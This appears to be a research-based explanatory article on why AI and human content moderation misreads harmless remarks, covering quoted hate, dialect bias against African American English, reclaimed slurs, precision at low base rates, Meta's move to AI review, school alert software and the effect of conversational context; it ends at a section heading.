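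Newer models do better still, though not all of them do well. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four that Wang and Song tested, wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 denouncements that quote hate, compared with 146 for Perspective. HateCheck results may overstate how well the models do, because the test sentences have been public for years and could be in the models' training data. The sentences also state their disapproval plainly, while a real commenter might only repeat the offensive line and add "wow".

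In its explanations, MiniMax identified the texts as quotations but still objected to the derogatory phrase. If those explanations are accurate, the model applied a rule against repeating certain words rather than mistaking the speaker's purpose. More information about the speaker would then not change the verdict, but a policy that explicitly allows such quotation might.

Some of the remarks that systems mistakenly flagged in these tests were still abusive. All four of Wang and Song's models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 sentences, about ten times as many as chance would produce. Most were attacks on individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these attacks non-hateful because they don't target a protected group, but few platforms would want to keep them.

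### What the errors share

In all these cases, a harmless remark contains wording that often appears in hostile ones. Systems that rely on wording can also miss hostile remarks that are written politely. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services on datasets in which half the texts were hateful. On HateXplain, a collection of short posts with much explicit language, OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. On Social Bias Frames, where prejudice is more often implied, it flagged 9% of the harmless posts and missed 53% of the hateful ones. A single overall error rate can therefore mislead, because the same service was too strict about crude language and too lenient about insinuation. Moving its threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. The tests date from 2024, and the services have changed since.

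Counterspeech often states its disapproval in the same sentence as the remark it quotes, so a model can correct its reading without further information. Gligorić and colleagues got GPT-4 to do so with a better prompt. A mock threat or a friendly insult may contain no such sign, in which case only the relationship between the people, or the reply, can show how it was meant.

Direct address fits neither description. Someone who recommends an article to another reader is hiding nothing, and a person can tell from that sentence alone that it is harmless. Haiku misjudged the use of "you" even though the wording alone should have been enough to get it right. Neither the instruction nor the parent comment that Yue and Vance supplied corrected the mistake.

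## Are speakers of some dialects misread more often?

Nearly everyone writes "you", so a model's mistakes about direct address can affect any commenter. Other harmless wording is used mainly by one group of speakers, and when a system misclassifies it as hostile, that group gets most of the false positives.

The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak some or all of the time. In AAE, "his ass" can simply mean "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

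### From the raters to the classifier

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such scores in two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. Crowd workers had labelled the tweets for different kinds of toxic language. The team estimated each tweet's dialect with an existing model, built from 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from, which estimates how typical a tweet's words are of AAE or of "white-aligned" English. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely raters were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller collection) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

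The team then trained a classifier on each collection and checked its verdicts against the raters' labels.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive tweets called offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets called abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier had higher overall accuracy on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), even though it got nearly half of the non-offensive AAE tweets wrong. This was possible only because so few of the AAE test tweets were labeled non-offensive. The figures imply that raters had called at least 87% of them offensive. If some of those labels were wrong, the classifier was scored as correct for repeating them.

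For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. These classifiers also generally labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English.

Dialect and labels could be linked because the AAE tweets in these collections really were more abusive. Sap and colleagues therefore had separate groups of crowd workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, varying only the information each group received. One group had ordinary instructions, another saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race.

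| AAE tweets | Ordinary instructions | Told the dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from ordinary instructions are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. Topic and swearing can't explain the differences, because every group saw the same tweets. But fewer "offensive" labels don't necessarily mean more accurate ones, since nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they meant. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some raters may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced.

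The bias probably spreads from raters to classifiers through the training labels. A rater who doesn't know the dialect takes "his ass" as crude and marks the tweet offensive, and a classifier trained on such labels then flags other tweets with similar wording. Raters, like models, judge a phrase by the conversations in which they have encountered it, and for someone who knows few AAE speakers, most of those conversations were in other dialects.

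Misreadings can come from raters' beliefs as well as from unfamiliarity with a dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Telling such raters about the dialect may not help, and a classifier trained on their labels would learn both errors.

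Language models can pick up a bias before anyone labels a comment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research which found that developers' quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE) from training text. As few as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets contain AAE.

### Is it really the dialect?

The 2019 comparisons use a model that infers dialect from word choice. The words it associates with AAE include "ass" and a form of the n-word, which raters also tend to find offensive. AAE could therefore correlate with offensiveness ratings even if raters had no trouble with the rest of the dialect.

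To avoid relying on estimated dialect, Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race. On average, the first classifier gave tweets by Black participants a 20.0% probability of being offensive and tweets by white participants 13.5%. For a separate set of tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the figures were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap therefore remains without the dialect model but is smaller, as one would expect when Black users don't write every tweet in AAE. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the comparison assumes that both groups' tweets are equally toxic on average.

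People who write in different dialects may also write about different things. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found two topics especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with AAE. The smaller of Sap's two collections also began with a Twitter search for terms from a database of hate speech, so it contains far more slurs than ordinary tweets do. These differences may explain some of the correlation between dialect and labels.

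### Language models and matched sentences

A researcher can remove differences in topic by writing the same message in both dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) does this with 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. The AAE versions follow documented rules of the dialect, such as leaving out "is", using "ain't" and allowing several negatives in one sentence.

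Of 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 labeled the African American English (AAE) versions toxic more often, with an average gap of 9 percentage points. All 19 more often classified the AAE versions as expressing anger. That gap averaged 15 points and was statistically significant for nine models.

This experiment provides better evidence about dialect than the tweet collections do, but every message in it was confrontational, so it doesn't show how often a model mistakes a friendly AAE remark for an attack. The models also judged texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, which may have led them to compare the two, whereas a moderation system usually processes one comment at a time.

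Rule-made AAE may not sound like the AAE people write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied 17 reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it towards the answers people prefer. Reward models don't moderate comments, but their biases can pass into the models that do. All 17 scored standard English text higher than rule-made AAE versions of it. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models still scored the standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference.

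Unnatural wording is a plausible reason for the change. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated texts from one of the rewriting tools 4.7 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. The human-written pairs also differed in being mostly tweets, which the reward models scored without a preceding prompt. Still, the result is reason for caution about Törnberg's gap, because those messages also came from applying rules.

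*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), by contrast, says that artificial AAE underestimates the effect of the real dialect. The six models tested in that paper preferred to continue AAE text in standard English, but a preference for standard wording is different from a hostile reading. The research still lacks a test in which current models judge the toxicity of both single remarks written by AAE speakers and faithful human translations of them.

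Studies of real tweets avoid the unnatural wording, but the tweets they compare also differ in topic. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested systems that detect emotion. The false positive rate of one classifier, SpanEmo, rose from 25% on tweets with few AAE features to 60% on tweets with many. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, missed joy about 3.5 to 4 times as often in AAE as in general American English. Missing joy matters because it is one of the best signs that a rowdy message is friendly.

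Commercial moderation services make this kind of mistake too, but other mistakes are more common. *Lost in Moderation* examined 928 harmless texts that five services had flagged in 2024 and coded the likely reason for each error. Dialect accounted for 1% of the errors by Google's service and 7% of those by Amazon's and OpenAI's. These are shares of the errors, not error rates for AAE speakers, and they depend on how much AAE the test data contained.

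Merely mentioning a group caused more of the errors. When the researchers swapped neutral group names in otherwise identical sentences, the services generally gave higher hate scores to sentences about minorities, most consistently LGBTQ people. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic. People often talk about groups they belong to, so this error can affect them whatever dialect they use.

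### Singlish and romanised Hindi

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in words from Malay, Tamil and several Chinese languages. *LionGuard* (2024), which introduced a classifier for Singlish, quotes a forum comment about old men who had been "drinking there for a few hours liao", where "liao" means "already". Another of the paper's examples is "ceca", a slur for Indian people that began as the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India. A system that hasn't learned this use may treat the slur as an ordinary abbreviation.

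The classifier's successor, *LionGuard 2* (2025), had higher F-scores than commercial and open moderation systems across 17 datasets from Singapore and elsewhere, so training on local language helps. But an F-score doesn't show whether the other systems were flagging too much harmless Singlish or missing too much abuse.

Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems could tell hateful texts from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages was wider for those systems.

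### Reclaimed slurs and mock insults

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use without hostility, often to express pride or solidarity. A reader usually can't recognise this use without knowing who is speaking.

Sabadin and colleagues point out that the four systems in the original HateCheck study correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of its reclaimed slurs as non-hateful. They almost always labeled harmless swearing correctly. Their training data apparently included plenty of friendly profanity but few sentences like "We fought hard for queer rights."

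Mock insults cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade insults in a friendly way, which helps them prepare for real hostility. The comparison doesn't give a false positive rate, and some of the difference may come from white nationalists who express their views politely. But it suggests that the score follows crude wording more closely than hostility.

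Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, tested this kind of speech more directly. They took 109 apparently harmless uses of slurs from tweets by people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns, turned them into templates such as "i love being a himbo [SLUR]", and filled the templates with slurs from a list of eight. Six transgender or non-binary raters judged whether each text would be harmful if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and if the author did not.

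All the language models did worst on texts with signs that the author belonged to the group, with F-scores of 0.24 or lower. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step helped only a little. The problem is probably smaller on an ordinary feed, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that the Detoxify classifier already rated as highly toxic. F-scores also tend to be low when few of the texts are harmful.

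Members of a group don't always agree on which uses of a slur count as reclaimed. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. Six to nine members of the targeted group rated the posts for each slur. Their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The raters came from networks for AI researchers and saw only the text, so people who knew the writers of the posts might have agreed more.

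The raters also said whether they would want a system to report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. Perspective gives one score for both cases. For the n-word, the average gap between that score and the share of raters who wanted a report was 0.14 when they imagined an outsider and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as if outsiders had written them. For the other two slurs, the gaps were similar in both cases.

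Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave the same posts to eight newer systems, four built for moderation and four general language models. Agreement with the raters' majority vote was low overall. It was highest for the b-word and no better than chance for the n-word in almost every system. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

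That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because agreement among the raters follows the same order. If group members agree no better than chance about the n-word, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and even a system that correctly identified every author's intent might not match it.

Other results in the study depend less on the vote. WildGuard, which was designed for requests to chatbots, flagged every post in which the raters considered the slur reclaimed. Llama Guard 3 nearly always put the posts it flagged in its hate category, whether the raters considered the slur reclaimed or derogatory. Its policy defines hate as demeaning or dehumanising people, which friendly use within a group doesn't do. All eight systems in the study are at least a generation old.

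### Raters from inside and outside the group

One proposed remedy is to take labels from the people a post is about. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Mexicans and women. Each post had six ratings, three from members of the group and three from outsiders.

Outsiders and group members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people, Jewish people and Black people. In posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Adding an invented conversation changed some verdicts in each direction. Relying on group members can therefore make moderation stricter as well as more lenient.

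These labels are better evidence of harm than of intent. A language model generated the posts, so there was no author whose intent the raters could identify or misread. Membership also means belonging to the group under discussion, not sharing the speaker's dialect.

Suvarna and colleagues trained a Llama model on different sets of labels and compared its judgments with those of group members on 669 test posts.

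| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Group members | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from simply training on this kind of post. The difference between using members' labels alone and combining both groups' labels is about two posts.

### What the corrections cost

Telling raters about the dialect may lead them to excuse some real insults. Developers can also change how they train the classifier. Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, in which one part of a system learns to detect abuse while another learns to predict the dialect from the first part's internal numbers. The first part also learns to make the dialect harder to predict, so that its verdict depends less on dialect. This substantially reduced false positives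 on African American English (AAE). But the classifier still learned from the same sort of raters' labels, including any misreadings.

Changing a prompt is easier. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, which made GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's moderation service better at identifying reclaimed slurs but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They also added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F-score for reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so more real abuse could get through.

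Another approach is to guess who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to estimate from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ, and used that estimate to help identify reclaimed slurs. This supplies some of the missing context, but a platform that did this would be inferring users' sexuality or gender identity, which many would object to. Group members who say little about themselves would benefit less, and a hostile outsider could fake a profile. Even a correct guess about membership wouldn't show intent, since people can use a slur to hurt someone in their own group.

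Sabadin and colleagues argue that if a platform makes its system less sensitive to a dialect, its speakers also lose protection from abuse. Reports that count only false positives can hide this loss. In their tests, the language a system read least accurately could appear to be the one it treated most fairly, because a system that recognises little in a language may flag hardly anything, even abuse.

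## How often are the flags wrong on real platforms?

Violations are rare on a live platform, so even a small false positive rate produces a large number of wrong flags.

Suppose a system checks a million remarks, of which 1% break the rules. It catches 90% of the 10,000 violations and mistakenly flags 5% of the 990,000 other remarks. That makes 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 15%. The table shows how precision changes if the 5% false positive rate is ten times lower, or if violations are rarer.

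| Remarks that violate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 2,700 | 49,850 | 5% |
| 0.3% | 0.5% | 2,700 | 4,985 | 35% |

Catching more violations barely raises precision. If the system in the first row caught all 10,000, its precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. A platform therefore can't tell from the detection rate alone how often a flag will be right.

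### A day of Twitter

The 0.3% in the table is close to the share of hate speech on Twitter in 2022. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, started with all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, from one day that September. They sampled 540,000 of them, drawing from eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and from users in the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya.

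Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. "Offensive" meant insults and profanity that did not target a protected group, which the hate speech policy allowed. Of the 240,000 tweets drawn at random in the eight languages, 706 were hateful, or 0.3%. The paper's main text gives a higher average of 0.42%.

The team then ran Perspective, GPT-5.1 and up to five popular open classifiers per language on these tweets. They compared the classifiers by average precision, which summarises how precise a classifier remains as its threshold is lowered to find more of the hateful tweets. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of tweets that are hateful, here 0.003. Perspective, which closes on 31 December, scored highest in all eight languages, including 0.31 for French, 0.28 for Spanish, 0.11 for English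 and 0.02 for Turkish.

These scores are far better than chance but much too low for automatic removal. No threshold let a classifier find most of the hate without also flagging many other tweets. GPT-5.1, which answered only "hate" or "not hate", found a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. Its prompt may be partly responsible, because it also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the raters looked for direct attacks and incitement to violence. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and newer models may do better.

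Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of tweets that the best classifiers scored highest to see what caused the errors. On average, 38% of these tweets were offensive but not hateful. Most of the other misclassified tweets quoted or mentioned hate, or had a meaning that depended on context or an unusual spelling.

Only some of these mistakes involve misattributed intent. A system that labels a crude insult as hate speech has applied the wrong rule, but it may be right that the writer meant to insult someone, and another rule might forbid the tweet anyway. If the system flags a quotation, it has probably mistaken the writer's purpose. The study doesn't count these errors separately, so its precision figures can't be used to calculate how often intent was misread.

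The raters also saw only the text, so any private joke they took for hate counts as hate here.

### Adding human reviewers

The classifiers were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which ones to remove. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so moderators could find that half by reading the highest-scoring tweets first. If 0.3% of all tweets are hateful, they would have to read about 20 of those high-scoring tweets for each hateful one they found.

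Tonneau and colleagues simulated this kind of review. Software ranked tweets by their hate score and by how many likes, replies and shares they received in the first ten minutes. Three moderators then read each of the top tweets, at 100 an hour. The staff Twitter reported in 2023, scaled down to the share of work that concerned hate speech, would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets this way. Preventing 80% of it would take roughly 20,000 moderators. The paper's two baseline estimates of the cost are 2.9% and 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue.

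The target is achievable because hateful engagement is concentrated in a few tweets. Two thirds of the hateful tweets got no response in ten minutes, and the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of the engagement. A platform that ranks tweets this way spends its moderators' time on the most widely seen posts. A misread joke between two friends would probably stay far down the queue, though it could still be taken down if the platform also removes tweets automatically.

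The simulation assumes that moderators remove the hateful tweets they read, and it doesn't count harmless tweets they remove by mistake. Moderators would make some of these mistakes, since even the trained raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). Three moderators who see the same isolated text can also all make the same mistake.

None of these figures is Twitter's own error rate. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The data can't show how many harmless tweets Twitter took down, because its records don't distinguish tweets the platform removed from tweets users deleted.

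### Who decides that a flag is wrong?

An error rate also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared three sets of decisions about the same ten comments from AOL's news pages. One set came from the AI-assisted system of OpenWeb, which supplies AOL's comment sections, and another from OpenWeb's professional moderators. The third came from 863 registered users, who saw the text without the thread, headline or commenter's name. Two comments fell into each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

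The AI system published seven of the comments and the professionals published five. Users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions. The AI was wrong about four comments by the professionals' standard and four by the standard of the users' majority, but only one comment is on both lists. Two of those majorities were within one percentage point of an even split, so a slightly different group of users could have changed the second count.

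Users agreed with the AI in 65% of decisions and with the professionals in 54%. That doesn't mean the AI understood the comments better, because it chose to publish comments nearly as often as the users did. The two would have agreed 56% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for users and professionals. The AI's decision to publish wasn't final, since a moderator still checked the comment afterwards.

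Much of the disagreement was about the rule rather than what the comments meant. In 35% of decisions to publish, users said the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. These users could agree with a moderator that the writer meant to be nasty and still call the removal a mistake.

Users mentioned a lack of context in only 1.5% of the decisions to publish. Most picked their reason from a fixed list, so this figure may understate their doubts. Still, it fits Schegloff's observation that overhearers can misunderstand a remark without noticing any ambiguity. Barnoy and OpenWeb chose the comments as typical examples of problem content, and ten such comments can't show how often the system is wrong across a whole site.

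### The same sentence in seven systems

Platforms that buy different systems will also get different errors. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates and had seven systems score each one from 0 to 1. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models, and Perspective. Most sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call to action.

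On the hateful sentences, the average score was 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service and 0.51 for Perspective. These averages are hard to compare because a score of 0.5 need not mean the same thing in both systems, and a platform can set a different threshold for each. The differences between groups within each service are more informative. When the target was "Christians" instead of "woke people", OpenAI's average score rose from 0.42 to 0.81, but Perspective's rose only from 0.51 to 0.59. A platform using a threshold of 0.7 would treat the two groups differently under OpenAI's service but much the same under Perspective.

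The study also included positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where Fasching and Lelkes work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful despite the praise, whereas other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment. The same affectionate post using a reclaimed slur might therefore be removed from one platform and left up on another. The sentences are artificial, and the scores are out of date because the systems date from 2024. But the study gives good reason not to expect a single error rate for AI moderation.

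### Meta's move to AI review

Meta's platforms are the largest current test of AI moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its content enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would deploy these systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

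Meta reported in the announcement that, in early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples involved scams, fake celebrity accounts, a hijacked account and a fake online shop. Meta also said its systems can adapt to slang, code words and niche subcultures, but it gave no results for jokes, insults or threats, where this ability would matter most.

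Meta has moved content review to AI quickly. In June, Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cited an Axios report that AI already did half of Meta's content review. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) described a *Financial Times* report that Meta wanted AI's share to exceed 90% for some formats by the end of the year.

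In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and often removed posts they shouldn't have. The employees also said users found it harder than before to get mistakes fixed, Harrison Dupré reports. One employee said that even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anyone who could help with a subtle case. Some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to the *Guardian* article quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

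Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had given the same two figures in July, so both sets of figures may come from the same tests.

The 13% is a comparison with human reviewers, and Meta didn't say how often those reviewers are wrong. The invented numbers below show why that matters. Both rows fit Meta's statement if "mistakes" means wrong removals.

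| Human reviewers: right / wrong removals | New systems: right / wrong removals | Share of the new systems' removals that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 990 / 87 | 92% |
| 500 / 500 | 550 / 435 | 56% |

Several other things are unknown:

- whether a "mistake" is a wrong removal, a missed violation or either;
- who decided what the right answer was, and whether they saw the conversation;
- how the result varies by language and by type of violation;
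- whether the AI will review more posts than people did, in which case the total number of wrong removals could rise even if the rate falls.

For anyone interested in misread remarks, the main problem is that Meta's figure is an average. If the systems are much better at spotting scams, they could be worse at recognising jokes and still make fewer mistakes overall. The employees' complaints and Meta's figure could therefore both be true. However, complaints from a few anonymous employees cannot show how common the problem is, and people at Meta who deal with difficult cases see more failures than successes.

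### What appeals can and can't measure

Successful appeals seem to be a better source because they come from decisions about real users. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about their moderation decisions, how many decisions they reverse, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are.

A reversal rate is easy to misread, though. Take the system from the start of this section, with 9,000 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones, and suppose the platform removes every remark the system flags. If people appeal 5% of the wrong removals and 1% of the correct ones, the platform receives 2,565 appeals. If the second reviewer recognises 60% of the mistakes among those appeals and never restores a real violation, the platform reverses 1,485 decisions.

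A platform could truthfully report that 58% of appeals succeed, or that users got only 2.5% of its removals overturned, even though 85% of the removals were wrong. The 2.5% figure is low because most people didn't appeal and the reviewer repeated some of the software's mistakes. Reversal rates can still show a change over time, as long as the platform doesn't make appealing easier or harder in the meantime.

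Appeal figures also combine mistakes with different causes. The wrongful bans Constantin describes have little to do with misunderstood remarks. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, and Meta flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. Understanding Rodney's own posts would not have helped, because the platform was mistaken about who was using the account.

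More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The number shows how many people are dissatisfied, but not how many bans were wrong or how many involved a misread remark. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about, so these cases aren't evidence about the new systems.

To measure misattributed intent, a platform would have to record why it reversed each decision. A useful record would separate at least four causes: a misunderstood remark, use of the wrong rule, a software fault and a compromised account. The platform would also need to check a random sample of removals that nobody appealed.

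### Alerts in American schools

One of the few error rates from live use comes from schools. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence or self-harm. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that the companies do not disclose their false alarm rates, but the Associated Press obtained records from the district in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds to be nonissues.

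That implies a precision of a little over one third. School officials can find out more about a student than a paid rater can about a stranger, so their verdicts are probably better evidence of what happened. This total, too, includes different kinds of mistake. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also mistook photography students' pictures for nudity, and a student said it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The figures don't show how many alerts came from jokes.

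The district's officials say the software has also detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A school may reasonably accept several false alarms for each such threat if a false alarm leads only to a quick conversation with the student.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. Her friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a jail cell. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation.

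Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comments "wrong" and "stupid" but said the context showed they were not a threat. The earlier messages support her. The girl was answering a question from friends who had just called her Mexican, so the "we" in her message may even have made her one of the supposed targets. A stranger who saw only that sentence would have good reason to take it seriously, because it mentions a group, a day and a killing.

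The software was only one cause of what followed, because the school, the police and a court all dealt with the girl's case after the alert and none of them stopped it. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that the product is meant to help schools find early warning signs and step in before a problem reaches the police, and that the school had not used it that way. He wished the school had treated the message as "a teachable moment". Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. The girl's message didn't mention a school, so the law may not have applied even if she had meant it.

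## Does showing the system the conversation help?

Anyone who had read the Tennessee girl's earlier messages would have had good reason to doubt that she was making a threat. A platform could give its software such messages along with the remark. That helps only if context changes how people judge remarks and the software uses the context in much the same way. Researchers have better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

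### How often context changes people's verdicts

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the parent comment and the title of the discussion. The groups' majority labels differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. With context, the label changed from harmless to toxic for nine of these and from toxic to harmless for four. For example, "Great argument!" sounds like praise until one sees that it answers a comment calling someone "inherently stupid".

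In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos and colleagues made the same comparison for 10,000 random news comments from Civil Comments. Five new raters judged each comment with its parent comment in view, which the original raters had not seen. With the parent shown, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of the comments and rose for about 10%. These figures overstate the effect of context, because panels of different sizes rarely produce exactly the same share unless they are unanimous. The toxic-or-not label changed for 5.3% of the comments.

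Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, found a larger effect on Twitter. They had the same pool of crowd workers label 8,018 tweets twice, first with the earlier messages in the thread and about three months later without them. The workers labeled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw the thread. At least 8.4% of the labels therefore changed, and more if some tweets became abusive in context. The number of abusive labels fell more in longer threads, by 42% when there was one earlier message and by 56% when there were more than five.

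*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (Yu, Blanco and Hong, 2022) reports the largest effect. They collected 6,846 Reddit comments that either contained a hate word or replied to a comment that did, and asked raters to label each as hate, counterspeech or neutral. The label changed for 38.3% of the comments when raters saw the parent comment. Of the comments labelled counterspeech in context, only 26% had looked like counterspeech alone, while 55% had looked neutral and 19% had looked like hate. For example, one reply suggesting that the other person may be an asshole reads as plain abuse without the parent comment, which claims that women are stupid and full of hate.

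| Comments | Labels that changed | Judged toxic, abusive or hateful: alone → in context |
|---|---|---|
| 250 random, Wikipedia | 5.2% | 4.4% → 6.4% |
| 10,000 random, news sites | 5.3% | 7.2% → 1.2% |
| 8,018 in threads, Twitter | at least 8.4% | 18% → 10% |
| 6,846 chosen by hate words, Reddit | 38.3% | about 25% → 28% |

In the last row, context barely changed the number of Reddit comments that raters called hateful, but it changed which ones they were. More than a third of the comments that looked hateful alone did not look hateful in context. The 25% in that row is calculated from the published shares.

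### Why the figures range from 5% to 38%

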